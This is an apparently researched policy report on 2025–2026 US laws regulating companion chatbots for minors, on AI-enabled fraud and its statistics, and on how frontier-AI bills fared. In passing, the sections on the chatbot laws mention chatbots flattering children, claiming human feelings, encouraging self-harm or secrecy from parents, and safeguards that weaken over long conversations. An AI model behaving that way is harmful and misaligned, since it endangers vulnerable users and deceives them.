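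From July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they issued and what protocols they use, and the office will publish the data. The numbers will be hard to interpret, because a rise in referrals could mean more distressed users, more users overall or a more sensitive filter. Operators do not have to report deaths or cases in which the protocol failed.

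The biggest difference from New York's law is the private right of action, which lets injured people sue without waiting for the government. They can seek a court order, legal fees and the greater of their actual damages or $1,000 per violation. The $1,000 is trivial for a bereaved family, but the law also lets them point to a specific duty the company broke, instead of persuading a judge that general product-liability law covers a chatbot. Plaintiffs must still prove that the violation caused the injury.

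An earlier, stricter version of SB 243 required regular audits by independent third parties and banned reward systems that foster addictive use, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The American Academy of Pediatrics' California branch and Common Sense Media supported that version, and an industry coalition led by the trade group TechNet opposed it. A later legislative analysis reports that amendments replaced the audits with self-reporting and that the bill lost some supporters. This counts against the simplest form of selective blocking, because the industry fought the child-safety bill and the bill that passed was weaker.

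### Stricter laws in 2026

California and New York passed the most detailed chatbot rules. Washington (HB 2225), Oregon (SB 1546) and Georgia (SB 540) were among the states that enacted chatbot laws in 2026. According to *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026), Colorado's new law requires operators of any publicly available conversational AI service to estimate users' ages. Trade groups' summaries of the 2026 bills conflict in places, notably on Tennessee's SB 1493.

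| Law | In force | Main requirements | Who can sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law | November 2025 | Crisis referrals, notice that the chatbot is not human | Attorney general |
| California's SB 243 | January 2026 | The same, plus published protocols, annual reports and limited rules for known minors | Injured people |
| California's SB 1119 | January 2027, mostly from July | Age checks, risk assessments, limits on use and behaviour, audits | Public prosecutors, harmed children and their parents |
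| New York's S 9051 | January 2027 | Age checks, 12 prohibited features for minors | Attorney general |

Newsom signed SB 1119, named Adam's Law after Adam Raine, on 10 September 2026. The bill passed the state Senate with no votes against, and OpenAI supported it, as Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*. Some children's advocates wanted a stronger bill, and the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 1119* (2026) lists the Children's Advocacy Institute among the bill's opponents.

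*SB 1119* (GovBuddy, 2026) requires operators either to determine each user's age or to give everyone the protections meant for children. Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, an operator that allows children to use it must assess the risk that the chatbot will harm them. These harms include physical and financial injury, severe psychological harm, invasion of privacy and unlawful discrimination. The operator must then reasonably mitigate any risk it finds.

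The default settings turn off push notifications and the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations, and limit a child to one hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent with a linked account can change them. An operator may offer memory to users aged 16 and over if it has effective controls to keep safeguards from weakening over long conversations. Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from claiming to be conscious, expressing romantic interest in a child, encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support, or telling a child to hide its use from a parent.

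A child who suffers actual harm can sue, or a parent can sue on the child's behalf. There is no minimum award, and emotional harm counts only if it amounts to serious distress. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one.

The new law also appears to leave a six-month gap. It deletes SB 243's three rules for known minors when it takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of their replacements don't start until 1 July. In between, California would have no specific rule requiring break reminders for children or limits on sexual content, although SB 243's suicide protocol would still apply. Other laws may cover some of this conduct, and companies that have already built these features have little reason to remove them.

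Hochul signed S 9051 on 28 October, during her re-election campaign (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). She said there had been "too many tragic incidents that should have been stopped" (Gioino, 2026, *'As New York’s mom Governor, I’m taking action'*). The law prohibits 12 chatbot features for minors but leaves companion chatbots themselves legal, although people often describe it as a ban on them. The prohibited features include suggesting to a minor that the chatbot is human or has human emotions, claiming a personal or professional relationship, expressing personal opinions, flattering, and encouraging secrecy (New York State Senate, 2026, *S. 9051--B*). The attorney general can add other features that simulate companionship.

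The law covers almost any generative AI system that holds an ongoing conversation, which closes the gap that New York's first law left for general assistants. Operators may offer the 12 features only to users they have checked and found not to be minors, so an operator that doesn't check its users must remove the features for everyone. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $25,000. A court can also order a company to destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it, which could in principle include the company's main model.

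One of the 12 prohibitions could backfire. A chatbot may not use what a minor told it about his or her health more than 12 hours earlier, or in any previous session. The aim is presumably to stop apps from exploiting a child's vulnerabilities. But the text has no exception for safety, so a chatbot that learned on Monday that a girl was suicidal could not use that information on Tuesday. California's law avoids this problem because its definition of memory excludes information needed for a child's safety.

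### One message under two laws

Suppose a 15-year-old boy tells a companion app late one evening that he no longer wants to be alive.

New York's 2025 law requires a chatbot operator's system to try to detect messages about suicide or self-harm and refer the user to 988, a crisis text line or a similar service. On each day of use, the app must also tell the user that they are not talking to a human, and repeat this if they talk for three hours. The operator does not have to tell the user's parents, connect the user to anyone or end the conversation. The attorney general can sue an operator that has no protocol for detecting these messages and making referrals.

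Under Adam's Law, from July 2027, the operator must already have established that he is a child or be treating every user as one. It must refer him to a crisis service and then judge whether the threat is credible and imminent. If it is, the operator must notify a parent whose account is linked to his, connect him directly to 988 or an equivalent line, or do both. The law's text lets operators choose the direct connection instead of alerting a parent, although Lecher reports that they will have to alert parents. An operator that notifies a parent must tell the boy, and should not notify the parent if that would put him at risk of serious harm. It must also keep a record of the conversation for at least three years.

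California also requires the operator to take reasonable measures throughout the conversation to prevent the chatbot from encouraging self-harm or discouraging a child from talking to a suitable adult. If the child is badly hurt because the operator failed to take those measures, the parents can sue.

Neither law requires staff to read the conversation. California also lets the operator decide what is "credible and imminent", and the operator could set a high threshold to avoid false alarms. California's one-hour limit has no exception for a child in crisis, so a badly designed timer could cut a child off while he is asking for help.

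### Objections to the laws

Age checks worry people who think adults should be able to talk to a chatbot without identifying themselves. New York requires operators to offer at least one age check that either doesn't require government identification or keeps the user anonymous, and to delete the data immediately. In California, phones and computers will tell apps which age bracket a user belongs to, based on the age entered at account setup. This exposes less personal information than uploading a passport, but it will fail when a child borrows a parent's tablet. Eichen and Leong explain that operators will have to use methods such as facial analysis or identity documents for users who come through a web browser.

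An operator can avoid most of Adam's Law by excluding children, although it must still check ages. That may be the best outcome for an app built around romantic role-play, but it would be a loss if makers of general assistants also excluded children. The Business Council of New York State argued that S 9051 would "effectively ban minors" from increasingly essential tools, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. That seems exaggerated, because a company can comply by giving minors a version without the 12 features, though a small company may find it cheaper to turn them away.

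The free-speech objection is strongest against New York's law. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit that studies data protection and AI, told Levy that several of its categories are broad or undefined. She asked "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". If a 17-year-old asks which of two essay drafts is better and a chatbot says it prefers the second, it has arguably expressed a personal opinion. California prohibits only praise that is excessive and out of proportion to the context, which is easier to defend. New York's attorney general could narrow the categories by regulation, but a company would have to trust a future attorney general to keep them narrow.

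Judge Conway's refusal, early in Garcia's case, to treat a chatbot's output as speech gives the states only limited support. In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to check ages. Most of what chatbots write is lawful for children to read, so the decision does not settle whether a state can require age checks for ordinary conversation with a chatbot. *Newsom Signs Landmark California Children’s Online Safety Bills Into Law* (Hutchinson, 2026) quotes Kandi Parsons, a lawyer who expects legal challenges if states pass more restrictive laws. Requirements for notices and crisis referrals are probably easier to defend in court than limits on the opinions a chatbot can express.

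ITIF objects that legislators are applying to chatbots the same age verification, content restrictions and bans that it thinks did not work for social media. It also warns of a patchwork of state rules, with nearly 100 chatbot bills introduced by August 2026. State rules do differ, but they may be less burdensome than the number of bills suggests. Eichen and Leong note that Colorado's draft regulations would accept largely the same age estimation methods as California's.

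Other critics think the rules have too many gaps. Adam's Law exempts operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue from audits until 2032. The exemption would probably have covered Character.AI, so the companies most focused on selling companionship may be the last to be audited. It does address start-ups' objections to the cost of a nearly identical bill, which are described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2023* (2026). Requiring a cheaper audit for small companion apps would have been a better compromise than exempting them.

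### Bills in Congress

Congress has several bills on chatbots and minors but has not agreed on any. Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025. The bill would ban AI companions for minors and require chatbot operators to verify users' ages. It goes further than New York's ban on particular features.

Later proposals would mostly let children keep using chatbots. John Curtis, a Utah Republican, and Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the SAFE KIDS Act on 23 June 2026. Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) describes it as a federal framework for child safety, privacy and parental control. A July bill from Senators Andy Kim and Jon Husted would require parental safeguards and prohibit chatbots from encouraging self-harm or engaging in romantic interactions with children,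 according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026).

PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) reports that the House passed a package of online child-safety measures by a large majority on 29 June. On 5 August a Senate committee advanced four bills on addictive design and AI chatbots. One was the Kids Online Safety Act, a social media bill that Blumenthal has promoted since 2022. The committee sent it to the Senate floor unanimously, according to Hagen's *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act* (2026). Several senators had called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

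Both chambers have voted for some form of child protection, so their dispute is about how strict the law should be. In late October Levy still described Congress as "doing little to regulate AI". Any bill that has not passed both chambers before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to start again.

Congress has struggled to finish even bills that almost everyone claims to support, so opposition to regulating frontier AI cannot fully explain federal inaction. The Take It Down Act passed partly because both chambers accepted the same text.

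### Would these duties reduce catastrophic risk?

Many of the duties in these laws would not help prevent a catastrophe. A break reminder, a two-hour limit or a referral to the 988 crisis line would not stop someone from using a model to plan a biological attack. Age checks would not help either, since the people most likely to attempt one are adults. The laws also don't require companies to protect their models from theft, which SB 1047 would have done.

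Risk assessments are more promising. Adam's Law requires an operator to look for dangers before release and reduce them. SB 53 relies mainly on published plans and incident reports, so in this respect the state now demands more of a company whose chatbot might harm a child than of one whose model might help kill thousands of people. But the assessment only has to cover harm to children from their own use of the chatbot, so an operator could test the chatbot thoroughly for grooming and self-harm without asking it about pathogens.

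Some of the technical work on protecting children might also reduce other risks. A safeguard that weakens over hundreds of messages can fail with a suicidal teenager or with someone patiently trying to get instructions for a weapon. If Adam's Law leads companies to fix this for children, they could apply the same methods to other dangerous requests. Reducing flattery and deception might also make models more trustworthy in general, but a company can comply by filtering what children see without changing the underlying model.

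By 2029 the largest operators must hire independent auditors, give them the documents they need and send the attorney general a summary of the findings. These audits could also give California experienced auditors and officials used to reading their reports, both of which a stricter frontier law would need. Frontier audits would also need scientists, because being able to check parental controls doesn't qualify an auditor to judge a model's virology capabilities.

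Incident reporting under Adam's Law has less in common with incident reporting under New York's RAISE Act than the shared name suggests. The RAISE Act requires developers of frontier models to alert regulators to threatening incidents within 72 hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Signs AI Curbs Bill Opposed by Tech Industry* (2025). Adam's Law instead creates channels for the public to complain to operators and to the attorney general. A company that learns a child has died after talking to its chatbot must preserve the records and try to notify a parent, but it does not have to tell the state. Requiring companies to report these deaths to the state would have been a modest addition, and would have given regulators practice in investigating AI failures.

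A year after SB 53 became law without audits, California required them for child safety, with the same revenue threshold. Encode AI, a youth-led group that had campaigned for SB 53, also supported Adam's Law. These links suggest rechannelling, but they do not by themselves show that frontier-risk campaigners introduced the audits, because the first version of SB 243 already contained them and legislators have proposed audits for many other technologies.

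Much of the rest came from the campaign against social media. New York's law relies on the age-check rules in the state's earlier law on addictive feeds. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that Hochul presented the new law as building on the earlier one. California's law borrows a standard from a 2024 social media law. We would expect this pattern from independent growth.

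Assemblyman Alex Bores worked on both subjects. Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) names him as a sponsor of New York's chatbot bill, which legislators wrote with the attorney general. He had also sponsored the RAISE Act, the state's frontier AI bill, which Hochul signed ten months earlier after amendments that brought it closer to SB 53, according to JD Supra's *New York Governor Signs Four AI-Related Bills; Vetoes Health Data Privacy Bill*. It is hard to tell whether the RAISE Act would have been stronger if Albany had not also been writing rules for chatbots, but its main provisions were settled before the legislature took up S 9051 in January 2026.

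## AI fraud: the losses and the laws that followed

Americans told the FBI that they lost nearly $900 million in 2025 to online crimes involving AI. Yet actual harm does not seem to be enough to produce AI legislation, since Congress has passed no law on AI fraud and the states have passed only a few. Most of the official response has dealt with phone calls, payments and advertising rather than AI.

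### How criminals use AI

Voice-cloning software copies a person's voice from a short recording, such as a clip on social media, and then speaks whatever the user types. Kasperowicz's *AI ‘voice clone’ scams increasingly hitting elderly Americans, senators warn* describes two cases from a letter senators sent to the FTC. An older couple believed a caller was their grandson and needed bail, and they almost sent him $9,400 before a bank official warned them. In Arizona, a mother heard what sounded like her daughter crying, and then a ransom demand. Consumer Reports' *More than 75,000 consumers urge FTC to crack down* describes a test of six free or cheap voice-cloning products, most of which had no meaningful safeguards against fraud.

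Video impersonation is rarer, but in January 2024 it cost Arup, a British engineering firm, about $25 million. An employee in its Hong Kong office got a message, apparently from the chief financial officer, about a secret transaction. The employee was suspicious until a video call with what looked like the officer and several colleagues, all of whom were deepfakes. The employee then made 15 transfers before checking with head office.

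Other fraudsters aim fake videos at the public. *The AI Deception Machine* (Winters, 2026), written testimony to the Senate for the Consumer Federation of America, describes a 2023 campaign in which a fake Elon Musk promoted a cryptocurrency platform called "Quantum AI". Victims saw invented account balances they could never withdraw, and one older Texan lost $10,000.

AI-written text attracts less attention than cloned voices but may matter more. Romance and investment scams can take weeks of friendly conversation, so labour is a large part of their cost. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) says that criminal groups in Southeast Asia run most cryptocurrency investment scams and use trafficked people as forced labour. A language model lets one person keep up many more conversations, without the spelling mistakes that used to give scammers away. Winters describes a toolkit called LoveGPT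 that connects ChatGPT to dating apps and messages several victims at once.

### What the loss figures measure

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center first labeled complaints as "AI related" in its 2025 figures, so there are no earlier figures to compare them with. It applied the label to 22,364 of about a million complaints (2%), but these accounted for 4% of the losses.

| Type of crime | All reported losses, 2025 | AI-related losses | AI share |
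|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8.6 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3.0 billion | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Tech support fraud | $2.1 billion | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and family scams | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | $798 million | $7 million | 0.9% |
| All internet crime | $20.9 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |

A complaint counts as AI related if it mentions AI. This undercounts AI fraud when victims never learn that a voice or message was synthetic, which the FBI thinks is common. It could also overcount it, because Winters notes that scammers often promise that an AI will trade cryptocurrency for the investor, and a complaint about such a scheme would mention AI even if the scammers used none. This may partly explain why investment fraud has such a high share.

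The figure for business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as an executive or supplier to get a company to send money, looks especially doubtful. It covers a year of AI-related losses across the United States, yet it is only slightly more than Arup lost in one incident. Either successful attacks are very rare or companies seldom recognise or report them. Scams that imitate a relative in distress, which politicians mention most often, account for only about $5 million.

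The FTC received 3 million fraud reports for 2025, according to Orrick's *FTC testifies before Congress on fraud prevention and consumer protection* (2026). People reported losing about $16 billion, including $3.5 billion to impostors. In announcing those losses, the FTC gave no figure for AI. Its total should not be added to the FBI's because the two agencies share complaints. Testifying for the GAO, Congress's audit office, Bagdoyan said in *Consumer Protection* (2026) that the government has no common definition of a scam and no single estimate of losses.

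British figures also don't show how much fraud involved AI. The Crime Survey for England and Wales, which includes unreported fraud, estimated about 4.1 million incidents in 2024. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, counted £1.17 billion stolen that year.

Estimates from outside government are much larger. The Consumer Federation of America put losses from AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion in 2025, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). That is about seven times the FBI's figure, and the federation's estimate for all online scams is also about seven times what the FBI recorded. Bagdoyan cites a 2015 Justice Department estimate that only 15% of fraud victims tell law enforcement. But nobody knows whether victims of AI fraud report it at the same rate as other victims, and multiplying the FBI's figure also multiplies any errors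 in which cases were labeled as AI fraud.

Consultancies' figures are weaker still, because they are forecasts rather than counts of what has happened. Retirement Living reports that a witness at a Senate hearing in July 2026 cited Deloitte's projection that generative AI could help push American fraud losses to $40 billion by 2027. That projection covers all fraud, but people often repeat it as a figure for AI fraud. Winters also cites a forecast by Boston Consulting Group that AI will cut the cost of running a scam by 90% or more. Both firms advise banks on fraud, so they have a commercial interest in alarming forecasts, though that doesn't make the forecasts wrong.

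### What governments did

American regulators acted quickly at first. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote. In February, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that AI voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law on robocalls, so callers need consent to use them. In NewsNation's *Phone scams in the age of AI*, Margot Saunders of the National Consumer Law Center said the FCC had "pointed to what has long been the law". The ruling gave state attorneys general a clearer basis for suing callers, but it helps little when the callers can't be found.

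The same month, the FTC finalized a rule against impersonating businesses and government agencies. A 2021 Supreme Court decision had made it much harder for the agency to win refunds for victims, and the rule partly restored that power. By June 2026, the FTC had brought a dozen cases under the rule and obtained more than $70 million for consumers. The cases it lists include some against sellers of debt relief and health insurance who posed as officials or large companies, and its case summaries do not mention AI.

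In 2024 the FTC also proposed to prohibit impersonating individuals, as when a scammer poses as someone's grandson. It asked whether the rule should cover AI companies that know, or have reason to know, that customers are using their products for harmful impersonation. That provision would have been the most important measure on AI fraud, because it would have reached the makers of the tools. The FTC had already left similar third-party liability out of its rule against impersonating businesses and government agencies, according to *FTC Targets AI and Potentially More in Impersonation-Fraud Rulemaking*.

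The proposal has stalled. Consumer Reports delivered a petition with more than 75,000 signatures asking the FTC to resume work on it, but the agency's *Protecting Older Consumers 2024–2025* (2025) omits it from its account of rulemaking. In December 2025 the FTC set aside its order against Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews, and narrowed the circumstances in which it would hold toolmakers liable.

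Bills in Congress have made little progress. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Neal Dunn, a Republican, introduced the AI Fraud Deterrence Act in November 2025. It would raise penalties for fraud committed with AI and make it a crime to use AI to impersonate federal officials, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI fraud bill seeks to criminalize deepfakes of federal officials* (2025). The Lobby's *AI Fraud Deterrence Act* (2025) records no action after the bill's referral to the House Judiciary Committee. A Senate bill from December 2025 would require people who use AI to imitate a human in calls or texts to disclose it, according to the law firm Steptoe (2026). The AI Fraud Accountability Act of March 2026 would prohibit digital impersonation for fraud. The House sent it to four committees, and none had acted by June, according to Congress Docket's *AI Fraud Accountability Act* (2026).

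General fraud bills have done better. Winters reports that the House Financial Services Committee voted 51 to 0 for the STOP Act, which would help banks briefly hold suspicious transfers. The Senate's SCAM Act would require platforms to verify their advertisers' identities. Either could prevent a good deal of AI fraud without anyone having to prove that AI was involved.

New Hampshire created a crime of fraudulent use of deepfakes in 2024. In 2025 Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Washington made it a crime to use deepfakes to defraud people, in laws that also cover other abuses. New Jersey's law came largely from Francesca Mani's campaign against fake nudes. Tennessee went further in 2024 by allowing lawsuits against suppliers of tools whose main purpose is to copy people's voices without permission, but it was the music industry that pushed for that law.

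Governments abroad have also concentrated on payments. Since October 2024 British banks have had to reimburse most customers whom fraudsters trick into sending money, up to £85,000 per claim. Australia passed a law in February 2025 that allows fines of up to A$50 million for banks, telecoms companies and digital platforms that fail to take reasonable steps against scams. Bagdoyan reports that the Australian government credits its National Anti-Scam Centre with a 13.1% fall in reported losses from 2022 to 2023, though the centre only opened in mid-2023. China is an exception. Since January 2023 it has required providers of face- and voice-editing tools to tell users to get the consent of the person they imitate.

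### Did fraud produce fewer AI laws?

Fraud led to fewer AI laws than sexual deepfakes did. Congress passed the Take It Down Act, and nearly every state now has a law that covers AI-generated sexual images of adults, children or both.

The comparison with chatbots is closer. Congress has passed no law on either subject, although chatbot bills have got further. At least six states have chatbot laws and at least four have made fraud with deepfakes a crime, though a full count would depend on how many general deepfake laws are included. The larger difference is that California and New York regulate the chatbot itself, while the fraud laws mostly add a penalty for the fraudster and require nothing of the company that made the tool.

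### Why fraud took a different course

Existing law explains much of this. Federal wire fraud carries up to 20 years in prison whether or not the criminal uses a cloned voice, and the FTC has said there is "no AI exception" to consumer protection law. Publishing a sexual deepfake of an adult, by contrast, was not in itself a federal crime until 2025. Biometric Update's *Congress moves to confront the rise of deepfake fraud* describes growing concern in Washington that fraud laws have not kept up with the speed and reach of AI scams. But the bill it discusses would mainly raise penalties for conduct that is already illegal, which suggests the gap in criminal law is small. There is a real gap in the legal duties of those who make AI tools, and existing fraud law does not explain why legislators left it open.

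The location of many perpetrators abroad is a less convincing explanation. It is a good reason to doubt that longer sentences would achieve much, but many nudify sites are also based abroad, and legislators responded to them by putting duties on platforms and payment companies. They could have done the same with voice cloning.

Blame for a scam is also spread across many companies. Winters calls them the "scam stack": data brokers help criminals choose a target, an AI tool writes the script, a social network or phone company delivers it, and a bank moves the money. When a teenager dies after months of talking to ChatGPT, a single company made the product and holds the logs. Fraud campaigners do have a prominent corporate target in Meta, which the Consumer Federation of America is suing over scam advertisements. But that complaint is about advertising, so it leads to bills like the SCAM Act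 rather than rules for AI models.

Fraud has many victims, but they are often silent. Winters cites an AARP survey in which 38% of American adults said they had lost money to a scam or had their sensitive information misused. Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026) features a man who lost $800,000 of his retirement savings and is too ashamed to tell most of his family. People who hide what happened cannot become the named victims of a campaign. Very few fraud victims are children, and only 355 of the AI-related complaints to the FBI came from people under 18. People who send money to a stranger may also get less sympathy, however unfairly, than a bereaved parent or a girl whose classmates made a fake nude of her.

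Fraud victims had an organised advocate in AARP, which represents older Americans and is one of the country's largest lobbying groups. It joined a White House meeting on voice cloning. Wiscasset Newspaper's *AARP scam alert* describes its work in state legislatures and Congress on robocalls, gift cards and cryptocurrency. AARP also asks its members to lobby for rules on cryptocurrency kiosks, the machines where scammers tell victims to deposit cash. These are sensible priorities, since limits on kiosks protect people whether or not the scammer uses AI. But the most powerful group in the field has therefore spent much of its effort on how scammers reach victims and collect money, rather than on AI itself. The parents of Adam Raine and Sewell Setzer could not set AI aside in this way, because the product they blamed for their sons' deaths was an AI chatbot.

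This fits the independent growth explanation, but the FTC's retreat fits selective blocking better. In 2024 the agency was considering holding AI companies liable when fraudsters use their products. By the end of 2025 it had shelved the idea and reversed the Rytr order, citing the Trump administration's plan for promoting AI. Both parties supported preventing fraud throughout, so the resistance was to regulating the companies that make the tools.

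## Counting the bills: did frontier-risk legislation shrink?

State legislation on frontier AI risk in the US grew between 2023 and 2026. No state had a law on catastrophic AI risk before September 2025, and three had one by October 2026. Legislators wrote many more bills about sexual deepfakes and chatbots, but they did not drop frontier risk as those subjects became popular. This counts against the simplest version of the displacement argument, in which bills on those subjects replaced bills on frontier risk. However, the figures are rough, and a subject can receive less political effort even if the number of bills about it doesn't fall.

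### What the trackers counted

Some of the largest figures for 2026 come from Engine, a group that represents technology start-ups and objects to inconsistent state rules. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) reports more than 1,500 AI bills in 45 states. They include close to 100 chatbot bills in 34 states, and at least a dozen of those chatbot bills became law.

Two counts support the chatbot figures. *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session* (Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) found more than 60 chatbot bills in 30 states early in the year. By 1 July, New York University had counted more than 100 chatbot bills and 14 chatbot laws, according to *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026).

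The total number of bills varies by source. The *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation Tracker 2026* (2026) from MultiState, a firm that follows state legislation for clients, listed 1,561 bills in 45 states by March, and Engine may have used that number. The Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026) reports that the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), the legislatures' own association, listed just over 800 bills in 44 states and Washington, D.C., as of 20 March.

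The table combines these counts with others. Its totals for 2024 and 2025 are from MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, and those for 2023 are from Hatz and colleagues. Its deepfake-law figures are from Ballotpedia's *State of Deepfake Legislation 2025 Mid-Year Report* (2025) and *Deepfake policy in the United States*.

| Year | All state AI bills | Sexual deepfakes | Chatbots | Frontier models |
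|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 191 introduced, 14 enacted | No comparable count | No companion law | No law |
| 2024 | 635 introduced, 99 enacted | 52 laws on deepfakes of all kinds by July | No companion law | SB 1047 passed, then vetoed |
| 2025 | 1,208 introduced, 145 enacted | 42 laws by July; states with a law rise from 32 to 45 | 2 companion laws | 2 laws |
| 2026 | 1,561 introduced by March, 109 enacted by July | 46 states with a law by January | More than 100 bills; 14 laws by July, at least 16 by October | Bills in at least 7 states; 1 full law, 1 partial |

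There were perhaps ten chatbot bills for each frontier bill in 2026 because chatbot bills surged, not because frontier bills declined. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan write that chatbots and child safety "absorb the oxygen in state capitols", but the same article describes legislators "doubling down" on frontier models and names eight frontier bills in six states: Illinois, Massachusetts, Michigan, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah.

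The evidence that frontier bills were selectively blocked is weak. Chatbot bills became law in 14 of the 34 states that considered them, while only one of the six states with frontier bills, Illinois, passed a full frontier law. But the success rates per bill are similar, at roughly one in seven for chatbot bills and one in nine for frontier bills. There were so few frontier bills that one more law would change the comparison.

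### How categories, copies and carry-overs distort the counts

The largest disagreements between counts come from different definitions of an AI bill. MultiState includes bills on self-driving cars, facial recognition, study committees and spending on AI education. It counted 145 new laws for 2025, while Brennen counted 159 and *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later* (Jamison and Palacios Figueroa, 2026) counted roughly 100.

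Most of these laws put no duties on AI companies. The Institute for Family Studies (2026) found that only 26 of 136 AI laws from 2025 regulated those companies directly. The institute was disputing the White House's claim that states were overregulating AI, so it had a reason to prefer a low number. But MultiState's *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025* found private-sector mandates in only 28 of 144 laws, almost the same share.

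Counts of bills on a single subject have the same problem. CAID, another tracker, found 125 deepfake bills in 2025, while MultiState's *Deepfake Legislation in 2025 Dominates State AI Bills Signed into Law* (2025) had already found 301 partway through the year. MultiState also gives 68 both as the number of deepfake bills signed and as the number that dealt with sexual deepfakes. One of those is probably a mistake, since Ballotpedia found 64 deepfake laws and classified only 42 of them as sexual. Brennen counts two laws on companion chatbots in 2025, but Botero and Zweifel-Keegan cite a Future of Privacy Forum list of chatbot laws in five states, which includes laws that only require disclosure.

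One proposal can also appear as several bills. Public Citizen's *Tracker* shows that Idaho legislators introduced an election-deepfake bill in January 2024 and replaced it twice in February before passing the third version in March. A bill count would show that only one of three bills passed, although all three were versions of the same proposal. In California, the Assembly and Senate each passed a version of what became Adam's Law. Steptoe (2026) lists the two as a single entry, but a count of bill numbers would include both.

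Carry-over rules also distort the count. In 2026, 44 states were in the second year of a two-year session. Unfinished bills from 2025 stayed alive in 23 of them, while sponsors in the other 21 had to reintroduce theirs. A sponsor who keeps pursuing the same proposal therefore adds a new bill to the count in some states but not in others.

These problems matter most for frontier bills because there are so few of them. The Massachusetts bill reproduces California's text, so it took much less work to write than SB 53. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on condition that legislators amend it later, so one set of rules took two enactments. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan named three frontier bills in Illinois, but not SB 315, the one that passed. Counting by bill number gives three failures and one success for what may have been a single campaign.

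### The frontier laws passed in the same sessions

Newsom signed SB 53, a frontier law, two weeks before he signed the chatbot law SB 243, and New York, Illinois and Connecticut followed with their own frontier laws. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) describes the first two laws in the table, and *Notable AI, privacy bills hit finish line* (Duball and White, 2026) describes the other two.

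| Law | Signed | Main duties of large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | Publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk; report safety incidents, within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act | December 2025 | Publish and follow a similar plan; report safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | July 2026 | Similar duties, plus a report before each release and a yearly independent audit from 2028 |
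| Connecticut's SB 5 | 2026 | Let employees report risks anonymously, and update company leaders on the response |

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, praises the first three laws for relying on transparency, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. All three are weaker than SB 1047 because none lets a state stop a risky release, but the laws have become stricter over time. Illinois restored the annual audits that SB 53 had dropped, in the year with the most chatbot bills.

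In 2025 the two states that passed companion chatbot laws, California and New York, were also the only two to pass frontier-risk laws. If the subjects competed strongly for legislators' time, a state that passed one kind of law should have been less likely to pass the other. However, both states have full-time legislatures and Democratic majorities, so they may have had the time and votes to pass both.

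Party control explains more of the pattern. Brennen reports that by July 2026, eight states under full Republican control and six under full Democratic control had passed chatbot laws that year. Legislators introduced frontier bills in Republican-led Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah, but no Republican-led state has passed a full frontier law.

Connecticut looks the most like a case of displacement. SB 5 bars minors from using AI companions, but its frontier section only protects whistleblowers. Engine overstates the law by describing it as regulating frontier developers. Brennen notes that legislators did not require risk assessments, incident reports or audits. But the framework that nearly passed in Connecticut in 2024 was a general one for companies that develop or use AI, so it isn't clear that there was ever a strong frontier proposal to displace.

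### The bills that did shrink

Algorithmic discrimination, as when a hiring or lending system treats people unfairly because of their race, was the subject that lost the most ground in the states. In 2024 Colorado passed a broad law against it that required impact assessments and imposed a duty of care. In May 2026, before that law took effect, the state replaced it with one built mainly on notice and disclosure. Engine recounts that a company had challenged the original law in court and that the Justice Department had joined the case. Brennen calls the change across the country a "near total collapse" of broad protections, although New York's Senate passed a bill modelled on Colorado's first law.

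Narrow laws did well and broad ones did badly. A rule about companion chatbots affects a few kinds of product, and SB 53 affects a handful of developers, but Colorado's discrimination law covered employers, banks and insurers, all of which could lobby against it. This difference in breadth explains the outcomes better than a turn from forecast harms to present ones, since discrimination is a present harm and the laws against it did worse than the chatbot laws.

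### Legislators who sponsored both kinds of bill

Several of the most active legislators worked on frontier risk as well as present harms.

| Legislators | Present harms | Frontier risk |
|---|---|---|
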